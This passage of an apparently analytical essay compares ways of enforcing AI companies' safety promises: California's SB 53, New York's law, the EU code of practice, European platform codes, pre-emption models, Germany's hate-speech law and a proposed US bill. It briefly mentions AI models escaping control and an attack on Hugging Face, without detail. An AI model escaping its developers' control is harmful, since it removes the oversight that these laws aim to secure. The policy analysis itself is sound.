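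New York opened its registration website on 10 November 2026, and a week later its attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law. A separate state office will oversee incident reports. That office made its first full-time hire only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect in 2027.

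SB 53's fines are small for the companies subject to its main duties. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest of them and 0.01% for one with revenue of $10 billion, so it would have little effect on a decision whether to delay a valuable model by a month. Several violations would cost more, and a public finding that a company lied about safety could do far more damage than the fine.

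Nobody has yet measured whether SB 53 made companies safer. California must publish its first summary of incident reports in 2027, but companies do not have to report incidents like the Hugging Face attack. If the summary lists few incidents, that would not mean that few models had escaped control. Researchers could learn more by comparing each company's frameworks from before and after January 2026. If companies made their promises vaguer once they could be fined for breaking them, the law would have improved compliance partly by leading them to promise less.

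### Europe's code for AI models

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies and lets them show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose AI models have had to document their models and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act leaves many details open, so independent experts drafted the code, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

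Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

Signing mainly makes compliance easier to prove. The Commission said it would focus on whether signatories follow the code, and that companies outside it might receive more requests for information. The Commission can also take a signatory's commitments into account when setting a fine. Fines for these providers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore face a fine of €300 million, which gives it much more reason to take its promises seriously than California's $1 million penalty does.

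Under the Act, the Commission could start enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, with an extra year for models already on the market before August 2025. The Commission does not seem to have announced a fine in the first four months, but that is too short a time to judge the result. Comparing Meta, which refused to sign the code, with the signatories could eventually show what the code adds to the law, but not what the law itself achieves, because the Act binds them all.

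### When platforms saw the law coming

Europe's experience with content codes gives an earlier indication of how firms respond when the law backs their promises. In 2025 the EU brought its voluntary codes on hate speech and disinformation under the Digital Services Act. Signing is still voluntary, but the largest platforms must pay for a yearly independent audit that covers any commitments they have made under such codes. Regulators can treat a platform's compliance with those commitments as evidence that it is reducing the risks it creates. Platforms that break the Act itself can be fined up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

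Some platforms promised less as the change approached. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, found that the number of measures the largest platforms accepted under the disinformation code fell by about 31% between 2022 and early 2025, with the sharpest cuts in support for fact-checking. The keep, break or rewrite model predicts this when a law raises the penalty for breaking a promise but leaves firms free to change it. The law may not be the only cause, since American politics had also turned against fact-checking by then. The count covers only promises, and platforms may have dropped some that they were not keeping.

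Leaving a code does not free a platform from the Digital Services Act. Twitter, now X, withdrew from the disinformation code in 2023. In December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million under the Act for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising database and obstacles to researchers. For hate speech, the results since the conversion cannot show whether legal backing helped, because the Commission changed its testing method at the same time.

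The auditing arrangement is another reason for caution, because each platform chooses and pays its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. European regulators can check the audits and demand data themselves. This may keep auditors more honest than they were in Gujarat, but only if regulators use these powers.

### Can a promise prevent a law?

Firms sometimes make voluntary commitments so that legislators won't pass a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled how this could work in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, firms first decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and consumers then decide whether to pay to organise a campaign for stricter rules.

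Suppose, as a simplified example, that a law would give the public benefits worth 100, and a successful campaign for it would cost the public 30. Campaigning would then bring the public a net gain of 70. If firms voluntarily provide slightly more than 70, the public does better by not campaigning, and the firms avoid the stricter law. If campaigning costs only 10, firms must provide more than 90. If it costs more than 100, nobody will campaign and firms need not offer anything.

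This supports a more favourable view of pre-emption than critics usually take. In the example, the public is slightly better off than if it had campaigned and won, and the firms also save money. Maxwell and his co-authors also found that toxic emissions fell faster in American states where more people belonged to environmental groups, which the model predicts if such groups make campaigning cheaper.

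Two of the model's assumptions fit AI promises badly. Firms in the model cut their pollution before the public decides whether to campaign, whereas an AI company usually makes a promise about the future. Suppose the public accepts a promise worth 71 and ends its campaign, and the company then reduces the promise to 40. A law would now add 60. But if restarting the campaign costs 65, the public will accept 40, less than the 70 it could have had at the start.

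The model also assumes that the public knows what the voluntary measure is worth. People can see a fall in reported emissions more easily than they can judge a company's tests for dangerous abilities. If they think a promise is worth 71 when it is worth 20, they will give up a valuable law for very little.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary programmes weaken demand for laws. In experiments with voters, activists and government officials, they varied what participants learned about companies' voluntary environmental efforts. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

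The researchers controlled what participants learned, so the experiments are better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of industries with and without laws. But the experiments measured opinions about environmental rules, and a legislator's vote also depends on lobbying, party loyalty and events. A serious accident, for example, could quickly undo the reassurance a pledge had provided.

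### When a broken promise helps a law

A promise can also help bring about a law, especially if someone tests whether firms keep it. In 2015 Facebook, Google and Twitter agreed with the German government to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. A publicly funded youth protection organisation then tested how they handled such reports. In the results published in March 2017, Google's YouTube had removed 90% of the illegal content that ordinary users reported, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, used these figures to justify a bill with fines of up to €50 million, and parliament passed it that June.

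The German promise may have delayed the law by about a year, but it also produced evidence that helped the law pass. The threat of fines in Germany may also explain part of the rise in Facebook's removal rate that the EU's voluntary hate speech code seemed to have produced. The rate rose most between the first two rounds of tests under the code, and the second round began just after Maas announced his bill.

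There is some evidence that the law changed what people saw online. *Combating Online Hate Speech* (Andres and Slivko, 2021) compared German tweets with tweets from Austria, which had no such law at the time. Hateful language in the German tweets became moderately less intense after the law took effect. The comparison cannot fully separate the effect of Twitter removing tweets from the effect of users writing more carefully.

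SB 53 had a similar history, except that published frameworks took the place of test results. By 2025 legislators could read what several companies had promised, so it was hard for those companies to argue that writing a framework was impossible. The existing frameworks also limited how much the law required. California made companies follow the kind of document they had designed themselves, and let them decide how much safety was enough. After the Hugging Face attack, Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that Newsom should have signed his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024.

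Companies also tried to substitute voluntary commitments for the state's rules. *The Safe Harbor Trap* criticized a letter in which OpenAI asked California to accept international codes and federal agreements in place of state requirements. SB 53 contains a much narrower version of this idea. The state may let companies follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting, but only if the federal standards are at least as strict as California's. A company that chooses this option and fails to meet the federal standards violates California law.

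The September 2026 accord fits neither pattern neatly. The signatories joined while federal legislation was stalled, and Duball calls the accord a stopgap. President Trump opposed a federal law, and the Speaker of the House said that rapid technical progress and a lack of consensus had made an earlier set of legislative proposals obsolete. The accord cannot have caused this deadlock, which preceded it, and it came too late to prevent the laws in California and New York.

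The accord could still prolong the deadlock by reassuring voters and officials. If the experiments on environmental programmes are a guide, a pledge by the whole industry would reassure them most, so the absence of Microsoft and Amazon may limit this effect. The accord could also become an argument for overriding state laws, which members of Congress have already tried to do. To make a federal law more likely instead, it would have to produce evidence that legislators can use, such as the auditors' findings. The deadlines that companies agreed to in December do not require them to publish any such evidence.

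### Amodei's bill and the objections

Dario Amodei wants Congress to turn voluntary practices into law. In his November essay, he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators working inside AI companies. The legislation would also limit how quickly AI can be used to build stronger AI, and let the government control the pace of the most advanced development, including by blocking risky training. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, and he describes this and other unilateral measures as a sign that the company believes in these principles and a first step towards following them voluntarily.

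In the strategy that preceded SB 53, a company adopts a practice, shows that it is possible, and asks legislators to require it of everyone. Because a law would bind competitors too, this addresses the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. But a company that supplies the example also influences the standard. For instance, if Congress copied Anthropic's arrangement with evaluators, it would have to decide whether to copy the company's right to redact their findings.

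David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Critics who use the term this way suspect a leading company of seeking rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. A $5 million audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue 1% of that revenue, but a company with $10 billion only 0.05%. A compulsory wait between models could also protect the leader, because Anthropic loses part of its lead when it delays training alone but keeps that lead when every company must wait equally.

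These are good reasons to examine the details of a bill, but they do not show that voluntary promises would work better. Legislators can exempt small companies, as California and New York did, or charge large ones for audits. A company's interest in a rule does not make the rule wrong. Meta's chief executive drafted much of the September accord, so self-regulation gives leading companies at least as much influence over the terms as legislation does, without a legislature to revise them.

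Supporters of self-regulation can reasonably argue that companies can update a shared standard faster than Congress can amend a law. Alex Pascal and other critics reply that companies will keep taking risks as long as other people bear the costs, so Pascal wants legal liability as well as regulation. Liability would make a company pay for harm whether or not it had promised to prevent it. It would work less well for a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for, so rules for that case would have to take effect before the harm.

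Some AI companies now say they want such rules. Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that OpenAI and Anthropic both support a comprehensive bill that remains before Congress. Supporting the bill carries little risk for them while it has little chance of passing. Once it can pass, the changes they lobby for will be better evidence of what they want, as they were with SB 53, when legislators cut the audits and nine-tenths of the maximum fine.
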